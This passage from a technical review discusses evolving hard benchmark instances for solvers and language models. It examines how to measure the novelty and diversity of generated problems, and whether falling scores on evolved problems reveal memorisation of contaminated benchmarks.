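| SAT, 200 variables | Fastest of three solvers | 12.0 | 0.47 | 26 |
| Travelling salesman, 20 cities | Concorde | 7.99 | 0.79 | 10 |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 points | Concorde | 0.48 | 0.28 | Under 2 |
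| Flow shop, 10 jobs on 5 machines | CP Optimizer | 238.6 | 4.50 | 53 |

Harder instances take longer to test, so an equal number of trials gives the guided search more computing time and slightly favours it. For several problems, Fravel and colleagues compensated by giving the random search up to six times as many trials. The small gain on the Hamiltonian cycle problem may be due to the size of the network, the way they encoded it or the search budget, but their experiments cannot show which.

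Concorde makes some random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. It took 9.97 seconds to solve one evolved set of cities with the seeds used in the search, but 1.31 seconds with new ones. Most of the set's apparent difficulty was due to chance, because the search had selected for sets that happened to be slow to solve with its seeds. The table's figures for both Concorde problems come from new seeds.

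The evolved instances were harder than many published ones, but not harder than those experts had designed to be hard. Of 498 SAT competition formulas of the same size or smaller, 78% were easier than the easier of the two best evolved formulas. The rest all belonged to seven families built around a hidden contradiction. The evolved 20-city instance took 3.6 times as long to solve as the hardest of 58 classical instances, which has 229 cities. But in a collection designed to slow Concorde down, 23 of 40 instances exceeded the 60-second limit.

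Much of the difficulty can lie in proving that an answer is optimal rather than in finding a good one. On the 20-city instance, a simple local search came within 1% of the shortest tour in 262 of 300 starts. On another evolved instance, the difficulty lay more in finding a good tour, and the search came that close only 86 times. Instances can therefore slow the same solver in different ways.

### Hard for which solvers?

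For SAT, Fravel and colleagues measured difficulty against a portfolio, which is a set of solvers that work in different ways. An instance is as hard as it is for the fastest member:

$$H(I)=\min_i\,\mathrm{time}(S_i,I)$$

A classic formula encodes the false claim that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no more than one in each. One solver in the portfolio takes more than 60 seconds on it, but another detects that the pigeons are interchangeable and refutes it in 0.009 seconds. The formula therefore scores only 0.009, the fastest solver's time. Scoring by the fastest time stops the search from exploiting a weakness that only one solver has.

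Fravel and colleagues note that the portfolio objective "guarantees hardness only for the portfolio's members". Their best evolved formula took each of the portfolio's three solvers at least 12 seconds, and it took kissat, which was not used in the search, 9.2 seconds. But march, also not used in the search, solved it in 0.63 seconds. When they repeated the search with a portfolio that included march, the best formula took every member at least 1.36 seconds. That is over 130 times as long as a typical random formula by the same measure, but far less than the 12 seconds reached without march.

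In flow-shop scheduling, instances evolved to be hard for one solver were only sometimes hard for another. A six-job instance evolved against CP-SAT took that solver 18.2 seconds, but CP Optimizer solved it in 0.33. Larger instances evolved against CP Optimizer alone were also hard for CP-SAT, which could not prove an answer to the ten-job instance within ten minutes. Researchers have to test each time whether difficulty carries over, just as they have to test a benchmark evolved against some language models on held-out ones.

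The four studies took about 184,000 hours of processor time, much of it spent comparing search methods. Fravel and colleagues estimate that their recommended procedure needs a few hundred to a few thousand hours per problem. They propose that papers on new solvers report the hardest instances such a search finds, alongside results on standard benchmarks.

### Test functions written by language models

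Some solvers search for the lowest value of a mathematical function without using its formula. Researchers usually compare them on hand-written functions, but in 2026 several groups used language models to evolve new ones. The aim is usually to find functions on which some solvers do better than others.

*An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* pits a genetic algorithm against differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding differences between existing ones. Each solver runs 20 times on a function, and the generator ranks all 40 results from best to worst. The fitness is the favoured solver's share of the total of the ranks. If all 20 of its results beat all 20 of its rival's, it holds ranks 1 to 20, and the share is the lowest possible:

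$$\frac{1+2+\cdots+20}{1+2+\cdots+40}=\frac{210}{820}\approx0.256$$

The success rate of more than 80% in the paper's summary is the share of generator runs that reached the minimum: 8 of 10 when the genetic algorithm was meant to win, and 9 of 10 when differential evolution was. Asking the language model for the same number of functions without evolving them succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in the first case and 10 of 10 in the second. Evolving the functions therefore helped only when the genetic algorithm was meant to win, which is the harder case because differential evolution is generally the better solver on such functions.

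Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. In one successful run, the genetic algorithm's best value was 0.0007 and its rival's was 0.134, but in another, both were 0.270 to three significant figures. The function from the second run separates the solvers perfectly by rank, but the choice between them would hardly matter to a user.

The same problem appears in *Automatic Generation of Multi-Objective Optimization Benchmark Problems via Evolutionary Algorithms*, which extends the method to problems with two competing goals, such as low cost and high quality. It compares NSGA-II, which keeps solutions that no other solution beats on both goals, with MOEA/D, which combines the goals into single scores under many different weights. All five runs produced a problem on which NSGA-II completely beat MOEA/D. In the example shown, one goal varied over a range more than ten times as wide as the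 other and dominated MOEA/D's combined scores. Only two of five runs produced a problem that favoured MOEA/D, and in the example shown from those two, the median score was 0.9494 for MOEA/D and 0.9481 for NSGA-II.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Benchmark*, use ten solvers and two fitness scores. The first score rewards similarity to functions in a target collection, although they describe it as a measure of landscape diversity (a landscape is the pattern of peaks and valleys in a function). A neural network summarises each function in 16 numbers, and a new function scores highly if its summary is close to that of any one target. All the new functions could therefore score highly by resembling the same target, so variety has to come mainly from prompts that suggest different kinds of formula and from 32 weightings of the two scores.

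The second score is the standard deviation of the ten solvers' average results, after scaling them to run from 0 to 1. It is zero when all the solvers do equally well or badly. It is highest, at 0.5, when five solvers tie at the top and five at the bottom, while ten evenly spaced results score only 0.32. The score therefore favours functions that split the solvers into two groups over functions that rank all ten. Bossek and Wagner (2021), in *Generating Instances with Performance Differences for More Than Just Two Algorithms*, had proposed an alternative that multiplies neighbouring gaps. For three solvers with results $p_1\le p_2\le p_3$, the fitness is

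$$F=(p_2-p_1)(p_3-p_2)$$

This is zero whenever two of the three tie. Results of 0, 0.5 and 1 score 0.25, whereas results of 0, 0 and 1 score 0, despite having a larger standard deviation.

The system of Wang, Ma and colleagues took a standard set of 24 hand-written functions as its target and produced 24 new ones that separated the ten solvers more strongly and covered a wider range of difficulty. The system selected the new functions using the same ten solvers, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would separate other solvers.

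A language model can also write both a program that generates instances and a solver for them. *ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) evolves the two against each other. On ordinary instances with 400 cities, a solver from an earlier system called FunSearch produced tours 0.7% longer than the best known. On instances from the evolved generator, its tours were 10.0% longer. ACEvo's own solver did better than the other solvers on the evolved instances but slightly worse than FunSearch's on the ordinary ones, where its tours were 0.9% longer than the best known.

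## Measuring whether the new problems are new and varied

A valid, hard problem may still resemble one that a model has already seen, and a hundred such problems may all test the same idea. Novelty is how much problems differ from existing ones, and diversity is how much they differ from each other.

### Wording, numbers, structure and method

Suppose a problem asks how long a tap delivering 5 litres a minute takes to fill a 60-litre tank. The answer is 12 minutes. A generator can change this problem at four levels, and each makes a different kind of memorisation useless.

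| What changes | Example | What no longer helps | What still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A bath replaces the tank | The memorised text | The memorised answer, 12 |
| Numbers | 84 litres at 6 litres a minute | The memorised answer | The memorised calculation |
| Structure | The tank also leaks 2 litres a minute | The calculation as it stands | The same method, with one more step |
| Solution method | The flow slows in proportion to the space left, and the question is when the tank is half full | Dividing volume by rate | Experience with other problems of this kind, which need logarithms |

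Singh's test of paraphrasing showed that new wording alone achieves little. EvolMathEval's fresh seeds have new numbers, and BenchEvolver's change from differences to XOR requires a new method. But that method is new only relative to the seed, since building a number one binary digit at a time, as the XOR task requires, is a standard technique in programming contests.

### InfoSynth's measures

Garg and colleagues measure novelty and diversity without running any target models. An embedding model, which is a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, turns each problem statement into a list of 768 numbers. They treat the seeds as samples from a distribution $p$ and the new problems as samples from a distribution $q$. Novelty is the KL-divergence of $q$ from $p$, and diversity is the entropy of the set being measured, here $q$:

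$$\text{Novelty}=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx,\qquad \text{Diversity}=-\int q(x)\log q(x)\,dx$$

Novelty is high when many new problems lie where seeds are rare. For example, if 90% of the seeds concern lists and 10% concern geometry, while the new problems are split evenly between the two, the corresponding sum is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx0.51$. It would be zero if the proportions were the same. Diversity is highest when the new problems are spread evenly over the space.

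Nobody knows the true distributions, so Garg and colleagues estimate novelty from the distances between neighbouring problems:

$$\hat D=d\times\left(\text{average of }\ln\frac{s_i}{t_i}\right)+\ln\frac{n}{m-1}$$

There are $n$ seeds and $m$ new problems, and each vector has $d$ numbers. The distance from new problem $i$ to its $k$-th nearest seed is $s_i$, and the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new problems is $t_i$. The average runs over all the new problems.

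Suppose each vector is a single number, $k$ is 1, and the seeds lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3. New problems at 10, 11 and 12 are 7, 8 and 9 away from the nearest seed and 1 away from each other:

$$\hat D=\frac{\ln7+\ln8+\ln9}{3}+\ln\frac{4}{2}\approx2.07+0.69\approx2.77$$

The next table repeats the calculation for two other sets of new problems.

| New problems at | Distance to nearest seed | Distance to nearest new problem | Estimated novelty |
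|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 2.77 |
| 0.1, 1.1, 2.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −1.61 |
| 0.1, 0.1001, 0.1002 | About 0.1 | 0.0001 | 7.60 |

The second set contains only near-copies of three different seeds, and its estimate is negative, although a true KL-divergence can't be. Garg and colleagues also saw negative values when they compared a subset of LeetCode with the whole collection. They consider this harmless because they use the estimates only to rank datasets, and near-copies should rank low.

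The third set has a more serious problem, because it gets by far the highest score despite containing three near-copies of the same seed. The estimate depends on the ratio of two distances, so a set can score highly either because its problems are close together or because they are far from the seeds. Garg and colleagues use $k=4$, so only a cluster of at least five near-copies would produce this effect. They observed a milder form, in which highly novel sets tended to concentrate in regions with few seeds and were therefore less diverse. A generator should remove duplicates before measuring novelty and report diversity alongside it.

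The diversity estimate makes larger datasets look less diverse than they are, because each problem has closer neighbours. Garg and colleagues therefore compare samples of equal size. To compare LeetCode and MBPP, for example, they drew 150 problems from each, repeated this 250 times and averaged the results.

Distances between lists of 768 numbers are also a poor basis for estimating entropy, so a program called UMAP first compresses each list to a few numbers (8 to 12 are recommended). All the datasets in a comparison must go through the same compression, so novelty scores from different studies are not comparable.

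### What the vectors detect

To check the measures, Garg and colleagues applied them to published collections whose relationships they already knew. LeetCode and APPS, another collection of programming problems, scored high for novelty relative to MBPP, while HumanEval, which resembles MBPP, scored low. Whole collections were usually more diverse than their single-topic subsets. The exception was the mathematics subset of Codeforces, which looked widely dispersed, probably because its problems overlap with many other topics. The rankings stayed much the same with other embedding models and settings.

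These checks show that the measures can detect a change of topic or style across hundreds of problems, but not whether an individual problem needs a new solution. The vectors come only from the problem statements, and two very different statements can require the same algorithm.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this weakness. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. A model that learns to solve a semantic duplicate can also solve the benchmark problem, even if the two look different. For 75.9% of CodeForces problems, the 100 nearest texts in a training dataset included at least one duplicate, but the single nearest text was a duplicate for only 28.4%. A short or moderate distance to the nearest text is therefore weak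 evidence of whether a problem is new.

For GeneBench, Chen and colleagues took the vectors that ten of the tested models compute internally for each program, and checked whether the program's nearest neighbour was its own rewritten version. The table shows how often it was not, along with the average fall in the scores of all 13 tested models, as a percentage of their original scores. These measurements show large shifts in the vectors, although the paper remarks at one point that GeneBench lowers scores without a notable shift.

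| Source of the programs | Nearest neighbour was another program | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 97.7% | 14.9% (predicting inputs), 23.6% (predicting outputs) |
| Avatar | 78.0% | 60.5% (translation to Java) |
| HumanEval | 38.1% | 35.8% (repair) |
| ClassEval | 19.4% | 41.5% (repair) |

The vectors of the CRUXEval programs moved furthest, but the scores on those programs fell least. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The vectors moved a long way even though the rewritten programs behave exactly as before. The shifts were largest where GeneBench had added the most code relative to the original.

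One remedy is to describe the solution before measuring its distance. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which tests whether language models find original approaches to machine-learning tasks, describes a system in which a language model summarises each program so that differences in coding style have less influence on the vectors. The system uses the vectors only to find the most similar earlier programs, and a language model then judges how novel the approach is. A benchmark generator could do the same with reference solutions. *GENIE* (2026) found that existing measures were often sensitive to wording or to irrelevant properties, and it replaces a single overall distance with answers to specific questions about each text. Its tests cover only creative writing.

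### How generators enforce variety

InfoSynth creates three candidates at a time and keeps the two least similar to the seeds and to the problems it already holds. It measures similarity by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. Garg and colleagues write that this selection increased both novelty and diversity, but in their plot captions they write that it increased diversity and reduced novelty. A fall in novelty would fit the formula, since spreading the new problems out increases $t_i$, the distance in the denominator.

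With MBPP seeds, the selection also made the problems easier. In the harder-only condition, o4-mini's pass rate rose from 62.56% to 72.44%. Garg and colleagues suggest that the evolver has difficulty writing hard problems that are conceptually unlike the seeds. With LeetCode seeds, the pass rate rose from 42.33% to 48.02% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but fell from 49.08% to 45.76% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

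InfoSynth next removes near-duplicates with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much text two problems share. It works as follows:

1. Split each text into short overlapping fragments.
2. Put all possible fragments in a random order, and note which of each text's fragments comes first.
3. Repeat this with 250 random orders.
4. Calculate how often two texts have the same first fragment. This estimates the number of fragments they share, divided by the number that appear in either.
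5. Treat the texts as duplicates if the estimate is at least 0.75.

Two texts that contain 40 different fragments between them and share 30 are at this threshold. The filter would probably remove the tank problem with new numbers, because most of its words are the same, but keep a thoroughly reworded version with the same answer. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a similar filter, combined with a search for long matching phrases, on the semantic duplicates they had found. It removed 0.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and none of the MBPP duplicates. Combining all the methods they tried raised these figures to only 10.87% and 0.57%.

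BenchEvolver uses a language model to reject near-duplicates within each line of descent. It also uses a shared memory of mutations to require a larger increase in difficulty from a new candidate if the same family of mutations has already succeeded on another seed. For example, if the first mutation that changed a question from using a list to using a tree raised the difficulty by one level, the next might have to raise it by two.

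This rule sensibly discourages repetition without banning it, since a familiar kind of change can still produce a good problem. *BenchEvolver* does not specify how much larger the gain must be, and the acceptance test in its pseudocode omits the rule. The evolver's prompt includes at most 50 accepted ideas, but a run on 65 seeds can accept up to 195 problems, so the evolver may repeat an idea that is no longer in its prompt.

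### Experts count the algorithms

*BenchEvolver* gives more direct evidence of variety in methods. The six competitive programmers who rated the problems' difficulty and clarity also listed the algorithms and data structures each problem required. This blind review covered 100 lineages, with 72 seeds and 207 evolved problems. About 65% of the problems had two reviewers, whose lists were combined after merging synonyms.

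The number of distinct categories rose from 19 among the seeds to 30 among the evolved problems. Of the lineages reviewed, 95.6% added at least one category absent from their seed, and the average lineage added 2.54. Plain search and simulation made up 32.7% of the entries for the seeds, while the evolved problems used a wider range of advanced techniques. The average novelty rating rose from 2.21 to 3.10 on a five-point scale.

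The number of categories rose partly because there were more problems, since 207 problems would usually cover more categories than 72 even if they were no more varied. A lineage with several evolved problems also has several chances to add a category. Counting again with one randomly chosen evolved problem per seed would give a fairer comparison. Even so, an average of 2.54 new categories per lineage is good evidence that the solutions changed as well as the stories. These categories are new only to the lineage, and they include advanced techniques that competitive programmers already know well.

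### Correctness filters and novelty

Filtering and clean-up made InfoSynth's problem sets less novel. Garg and colleagues suggest this happened because the evolver has trouble with unfamiliar problems. If so, the filter removes some of the problems that a new benchmark most needs.

The estimator may explain part of the fall in estimated novelty. The same steps increased diversity, and removing tightly packed problems lowers the novelty estimate even if no remaining problem is closer to a seed. The clean-up also adds details to the problem statements, which changes their vectors. Garg and colleagues found no strong bias in the topics that survived. Reporting the average distance to the nearest seed before and after each step would show how much novelty the filter removes.

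### Distance from the seeds and absence from training data

All of these measures compare new problems with a known set, but contamination depends on training data, which is usually unpublished. Authors make very different claims about contamination. Wang and colleagues claimed in the first version of the EvolMathEval paper that their method eliminates the risk. Chen and colleagues call GeneBench's programs "immune to data contamination" because users can always generate new versions. Garg and colleagues say that their work "does not directly address" creating contamination-free benchmarks.

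EvolMathEval's claim is plausible for exact copies of the problems it builds itself. Five whole numbers between 1 and 20 allow 3.2 million combinations, even before the program chooses the equations. But word problems based on small systems of linear equations are common school exercises, so the method for solving them is familiar. When the generator evolves GSM8K problems instead, its operators keep the published answers, which a model may have memorised. The selection step doesn't reward novelty either. Wang and colleagues tried "semantic uniqueness" as a feature of the fitness function, but dropped it because it wasn't significantly related to accuracy ($p=0.791$).

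For GeneBench, Chen and colleagues repeated the evolution twice with different random seeds. On two of their three similarity measures, versions of the same program mostly scored between 0.60 and 0.80, where 1 means identical. A model that memorised the text of one version would therefore gain less on another. But all the versions behave alike, so an output memorised from one version is still correct for the others.

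Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. MBPP, one of InfoSynth's seed sets, has only a few hundred problems, so a new problem can be far from all of them and still have a duplicate elsewhere in the training data.

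To measure how much such duplicates help, they also trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or new versions of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on the originals. MuSR contains reasoning problems told as stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. The table shows percentage accuracy on the half used for training.

| Benchmark | No extra training | Exact copies | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|
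| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 85.7–87.5 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 55.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 28.0–39.2 |

Training on new versions of MuSR problems raised accuracy about as much as training on exact copies. New versions helped less on MBPP, and on ZebraLogic they barely helped or even lowered accuracy. The ZebraLogic result is harder to interpret because about half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo 3's training data. Accuracy rose just as much on the half of MuSR left out of this training, so the model had learned something about the type of problem, not only individual answers. A new problem that keeps a familiar logical structure may therefore still favour a model that trained on similar ones.

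A language model used as the evolver adds another risk, because it was trained on many published problems and may reproduce one of them when altering a seed. The result would look novel in any comparison with the seed set, but the target models may have trained on the same problem.

A generator could search an open collection, such as Olmo 3's training data, for problems with the same solution as a candidate. A match would be a good reason to reject the candidate, but finding none would be only weak evidence that a closed model trained on other data had not seen the problem. The date of generation provides a firmer but narrower guarantee, because a model cannot have trained on the output of a generator that ran after its training ended. It may still have trained on an older problem that the generator happened to reproduce. Later models could train on the new problems unless those problems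 are kept private.

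## What falling scores on evolved problems show about memorisation

Models often score much lower on evolved problems than on the published problems they came from. One possible conclusion is that the models had memorised the published answers. Memorisation would cause such a fall, but so would several other things:

- The evolved problems are harder, so even a model that had never seen the originals would do worse on them.
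- Added text or code distracts the model from the information it needs.
- The format is unfamiliar, for example because one prompt contains two linked problems.
- Some evolved problems are invalid, so the benchmark counts correct answers as failures.
- The generator kept the problems that the models failed.

The size of a fall in scores doesn't show what caused it. To attribute the fall to memorisation, an experiment has to rule out other causes by design or measure how much each one contributes.

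### The largest falls

The table shows the main results for three generators, averaged over the tested models. Like GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS are collections of arithmetic word problems. A relative fall is the drop in score divided by the original score, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a relative fall of 25%. All scores and falls are percentages.

| Generator and source of problems | Models | Original score | Evolved score | Average relative fall |
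|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolMathEval, GSM8K | 12 | 93.7 | 41.9 | 56.2 |
| EvolMathEval, SVAMP | 12 | 94.9 | 56.0 | 41.5 |
| EvolMathEval, MAWPS | 12 | 93.4 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GeneBench, four coding tasks | 13 | 51.2 | 36.7 | 35.2 |
| BenchEvolver, medium seeds | 8 | 96.5 | 69.6 | 27.9 |
| BenchEvolver, hard seeds | 8 | 87.0 | 45.7 | 47.6 |

Memorisation probably explains little of the EvolMathEval result. The same 12 models averaged 42% on the evolved GSM8K problems and a similar 38% on the problems that EvolMathEval builds from random numbers, which have no published originals to memorise. Wang and colleagues also tested ten of the models on GSM-PLUS, an earlier collection of altered GSM8K problems. They averaged 96% on GSM8K and 90% on GSM-PLUS, but only 46% on EvolMathEval's versions. If the models had relied heavily on memorised GSM8K answers, their scores should also have fallen sharply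 on GSM-PLUS, unless it had leaked into their training data as well.

Scores also fell more on collections with longer solutions. They fell most on GSM8K, whose solutions average 3.9 steps, followed by MAWPS with 2.2 and SVAMP with 2.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the operators add more difficulty to longer chains of reasoning. Three collections are too few to establish this, but it could explain the pattern without memorisation.

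EvolMathEval selects problems by features of their text rather than by each model's failures, so selection is unlikely to explain much of the fall. Lost or altered equations are also an unlikely cause, because the automatic check rarely found any. The other explanations remain possible, because the operators add distracting and sometimes contradictory sentences, and crossover changes the format.

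GeneBench rules out more of the alternative explanations. Its search favours complex code and does not use the tested models, so it cannot select problems because those models fail them. The rewritten programs also pass the original tests, so few of the problems should be invalid. But the programs are more complex and contain distracting code. In CRUXEval, where models predict a program's inputs or outputs, the average program grew from 49 to 304 tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that length does not cause the lower scores, because the evolved HumanEval programs are about as long as the original ClassEval ones and far below the models' length limits. This shows that the programs fit within those limits, but a longer program can still be harder to follow.

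The average of 35.2% also gives a lot of weight to models that could barely do the task. CodeLlama-13B's score on translating programs into Java fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, or from 12 of 250 programs to 2, which is a relative fall of 83%. DeepSeek-R1 translated 42 fewer programs correctly on the same task, but its relative fall was only 19% because it had started at 89.6%. Averaged over the five combinations of task and benchmark, the models lost 14.5 percentage points.

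The strongest models' scores fell only slightly on output prediction, from 98.5% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 99.0% to 96.0% for o4-mini. If these models had relied on recognising the exact text of the CRUXEval programs, rewriting the programs should have lowered their scores more, although any outputs they had memorised would still have been correct.

The score drops on BenchEvolver's problems are the least informative about memorisation, because its generator is designed to produce harder problems. Given the human reviews described earlier, invalid or confusing problems are unlikely to explain most of the drop. Selection against the two target models doesn't explain most of it either, because on the hard split they lost an average of 42 points and the six held-out models lost 41. But *BenchEvolver* has no comparison set of unseen problems as easy as the seeds, so the experiment can't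 show whether memorisation had raised the seed scores.

### New problems of the same difficulty

A better test compares published problems with new ones that are equally difficult. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned people to write GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent new ones that took a specified number of steps to solve.

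A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This step and a quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed another 170 to match the size of GSM8K's answers, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. This left 1,205 problems.

Several checks suggest that the match was close:

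- Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that memorisation caused part of the gap.

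Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable fall. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination, and suggest instead that a strong enough model learns to solve this kind of problem even if it has seen the test.

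GSM1k rules out all five alternative explanations reasonably well, and the falls it found are far smaller than EvolMathEval's 56% on problems from the same source. The two studies tested different models, so the difference doesn't prove that later models had memorised as little. GSM1k also measures only the advantage of having seen particular problems. Training on thousands of similar exercises would raise a model's scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k and leave the gap between them unchanged.

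### The same problem with new names or numbers

Changing an existing problem without making it harder is a test that takes less work. Guan and colleagues tried this with the code mutations described earlier. The table shows how often, as a percentage, four models correctly predicted the output of CRUXEval programs.

| Change to the programs | Programs it applies to | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
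|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 65.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 65.5 |
| Variables renamed in sequence | 785 | 63.9 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Variables renamed at random | 785 | 63.0 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 63.0 |
| Loops converted | 306 | 58.0 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| Constants replaced by sums or differences | 455 | 46.7 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 40.3 |

Renaming adds no steps to the calculation, and it lowered the scores of seven of the ten tested models by only 1 to 3 points. The other three, all StarCoder2 models, lost 5 to 21 points. These three are not trained to follow instructions, and Guan and colleagues warn that the three models' results are more subject to chance. Meaningful names can also help a model understand a program it has never seen, so even the small losses may not reflect memorisation at all.

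The ten models scored 9 to 25 points lower when constants were replaced, but this change adds arithmetic. The scores after each change also cover only the programs it applies to, whereas the original scores appear to cover all 800. If programs with loops or constants were already harder, part of the fall would have occurred without any change.

The same problem affects the largest falls in the study, which came from combining several changes. Llama 3.1 8B's score on translating CodeNet programs fell from 66.7% to 16.1% when the programs had new conditions, converted loops and replaced constants. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 41 programs, compared with 200 in the original benchmark. Each program had to contain a condition, a loop and a constant, so the set was probably harder than average even before the changes.

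Guan and colleagues also made a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, memorise the test by training it on CRUXEval for 20 passes. This roughly tripled its score on the original programs. The extra training made almost no difference on programs that combined converted loops, replaced constants and random names, but it still gave some advantage under two other combinations of changes. Heavy memorisation can therefore cause a very large fall in scores when programs are changed.

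This experiment is more informative than the other mutation results because it compares a contaminated model with an uncontaminated version of itself. Both versions face the same added difficulty, so only the difference between their falls reflects memorisation. Developers rarely provide an uncontaminated version of their models, but a set of unseen problems can serve a similar purpose:

$$\text{effect of memorisation}\approx\text{fall on published problems}-\text{fall on unseen problems}$$

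Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide data for such a comparison in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*. They wrote 230 small programs that put new random values into existing problems and recomputed the answers, with five variants per program. Half of the programs are based on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and half on LeetCode tasks that they reworded as mathematics questions, a form they think models are unlikely to have seen. They controlled the size of the numbers and the concepts by hand to keep the difficulty constant, and they found no significant increase in calculation errors.

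All 33 models did worse on the new values. On the MATH problems, scores fell by 4.5 to 15.1 points, and stronger models usually lost less. o3-mini went from 97.4% to 92.5%, DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to 92.5% and GPT-4o from 83.5% to 76.7%.

But the models lost almost as much on the LeetCode problems. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points on MATH and 9.8 on LeetCode, so the average effect of memorisation under the formula is only 0.1 points. This estimate could be too low if the models had learned the original LeetCode tasks and applied that knowledge to the reworded questions. The two groups also differ in difficulty, but the result still suggests that most of the fall has a cause common to both. One possible cause is that problem writers often choose numbers that work out neatly, and random values may not.

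A model that has memorised an answer should solve the original problem but fail on most of its variants. o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved the original but at most one of its five variants for 7 of the 115 MATH problems. Faulty question programs could also have produced this pattern for every model, as could the grading, which required answers to match character for character. Someone would need to read the failed variants to identify the cause.

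The results from repeated attempts are also evidence against memorisation as the main cause of the falling scores. Llama-3.2-3B solved 27% of the LeetCode variants with one attempt, 57% with up to ten, and close to 90% with about 200. A model that had only memorised the old answers would usually keep failing when the values changed. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since 200 attempts give many chances to guess an answer that is a small whole number.

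Even when a rewritten problem keeps its meaning, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model memorised the original if the generator was searching for failures. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes MaSTer, a system that rewrites a problem over several rounds, checking that the meaning stays the same and searching for a version that makes a particular model fail. This can expose weaknesses in the model, but a model that solves a problem 90% of the time, whatever its wording, will also eventually fail if the search tries enough versions.

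### The "Pseudo Aha Moment"

On problems with an approximate replacement, 77% to 100% of wrong answers came from a model treating the added vague condition as if it were exact. Wang and colleagues call this shortcut error a "Pseudo Aha Moment".

Their main example concerns fees for plumbing ($P$), gas ($G$), heating ($H$), security ($S$) and electricity ($E$):

$$P+5G-2H=64,\quad S=1,\quad -5P-2S-2H=-66$$
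$$-4P-0.5H=-38,\quad 3G+4H+5E=131$$

The second, third and fourth equations give a plumbing fee of 8 and a heating fee of 12. The first then gives a gas fee of 16, and the last gives an electricity fee of 7. The problem also includes a statement that the relationship between $-2S-2E$ and $-13$ "is unclear". DeepSeek-V3 wrote this as $-2S-2E=-13$ and got an electricity fee of 5.5.

This is a reasoning error rather than a defensible reading of the problem. A sentence that calls a relationship unclear does not state that two quantities are equal. DeepSeek-V3 had also already written down all five exact equations, but it never used the last one to check its answer. If it had solved the other equations and substituted 5.5, the left side of the last equation would have come to 123.5 instead of 131.

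Other wordings make the mistake more understandable. Wang and colleagues describe the added condition as an approximate equality, although the problem's text does not. If the text had given $-2S-2E$ as approximately $-13$, a solver would have had some reason to use it. The exact equations should still take priority, but the true value is $-16$, so the problem would have contained a doubtful claim. The published rates do not separate conditions that give no definite information from misleading ones.

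The rates also cover only wrong answers, so a model that solves 95 of 100 problems and uses the shortcut in all five failures has a rate of 100%, even though it rarely makes the mistake. A language model classified the failures, and its instructions described the vague condition as one "the student claimed to use", which may have encouraged it to answer yes. Two people independently classified 50 errors and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This shows that people can apply the category consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the language model was right.

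Distracting text caused DeepSeek-V3's error on the fee problem. The error is not evidence of memorisation, because the problem has no published original. A further experiment could tell the models to rely only on exact conditions. If their accuracy recovered, that would mean they could do the algebra but had misjudged which sentences to trust. Otherwise, they would have a more basic problem with their reasoning.

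### How long the added difficulty lasts

Evolved problems can separate models that score almost the same on the originals, which makes them useful even if they don't help measure memorisation. One example is LiveCodeBench-Plus, which mixes BenchEvolver's problems with 27 difficult ones from the original LiveCodeBench. The table shows single-attempt scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus from mid-2026, in percent, alongside scores on the medium-difficulty seeds.

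| Model | Medium seeds | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 54.1 |
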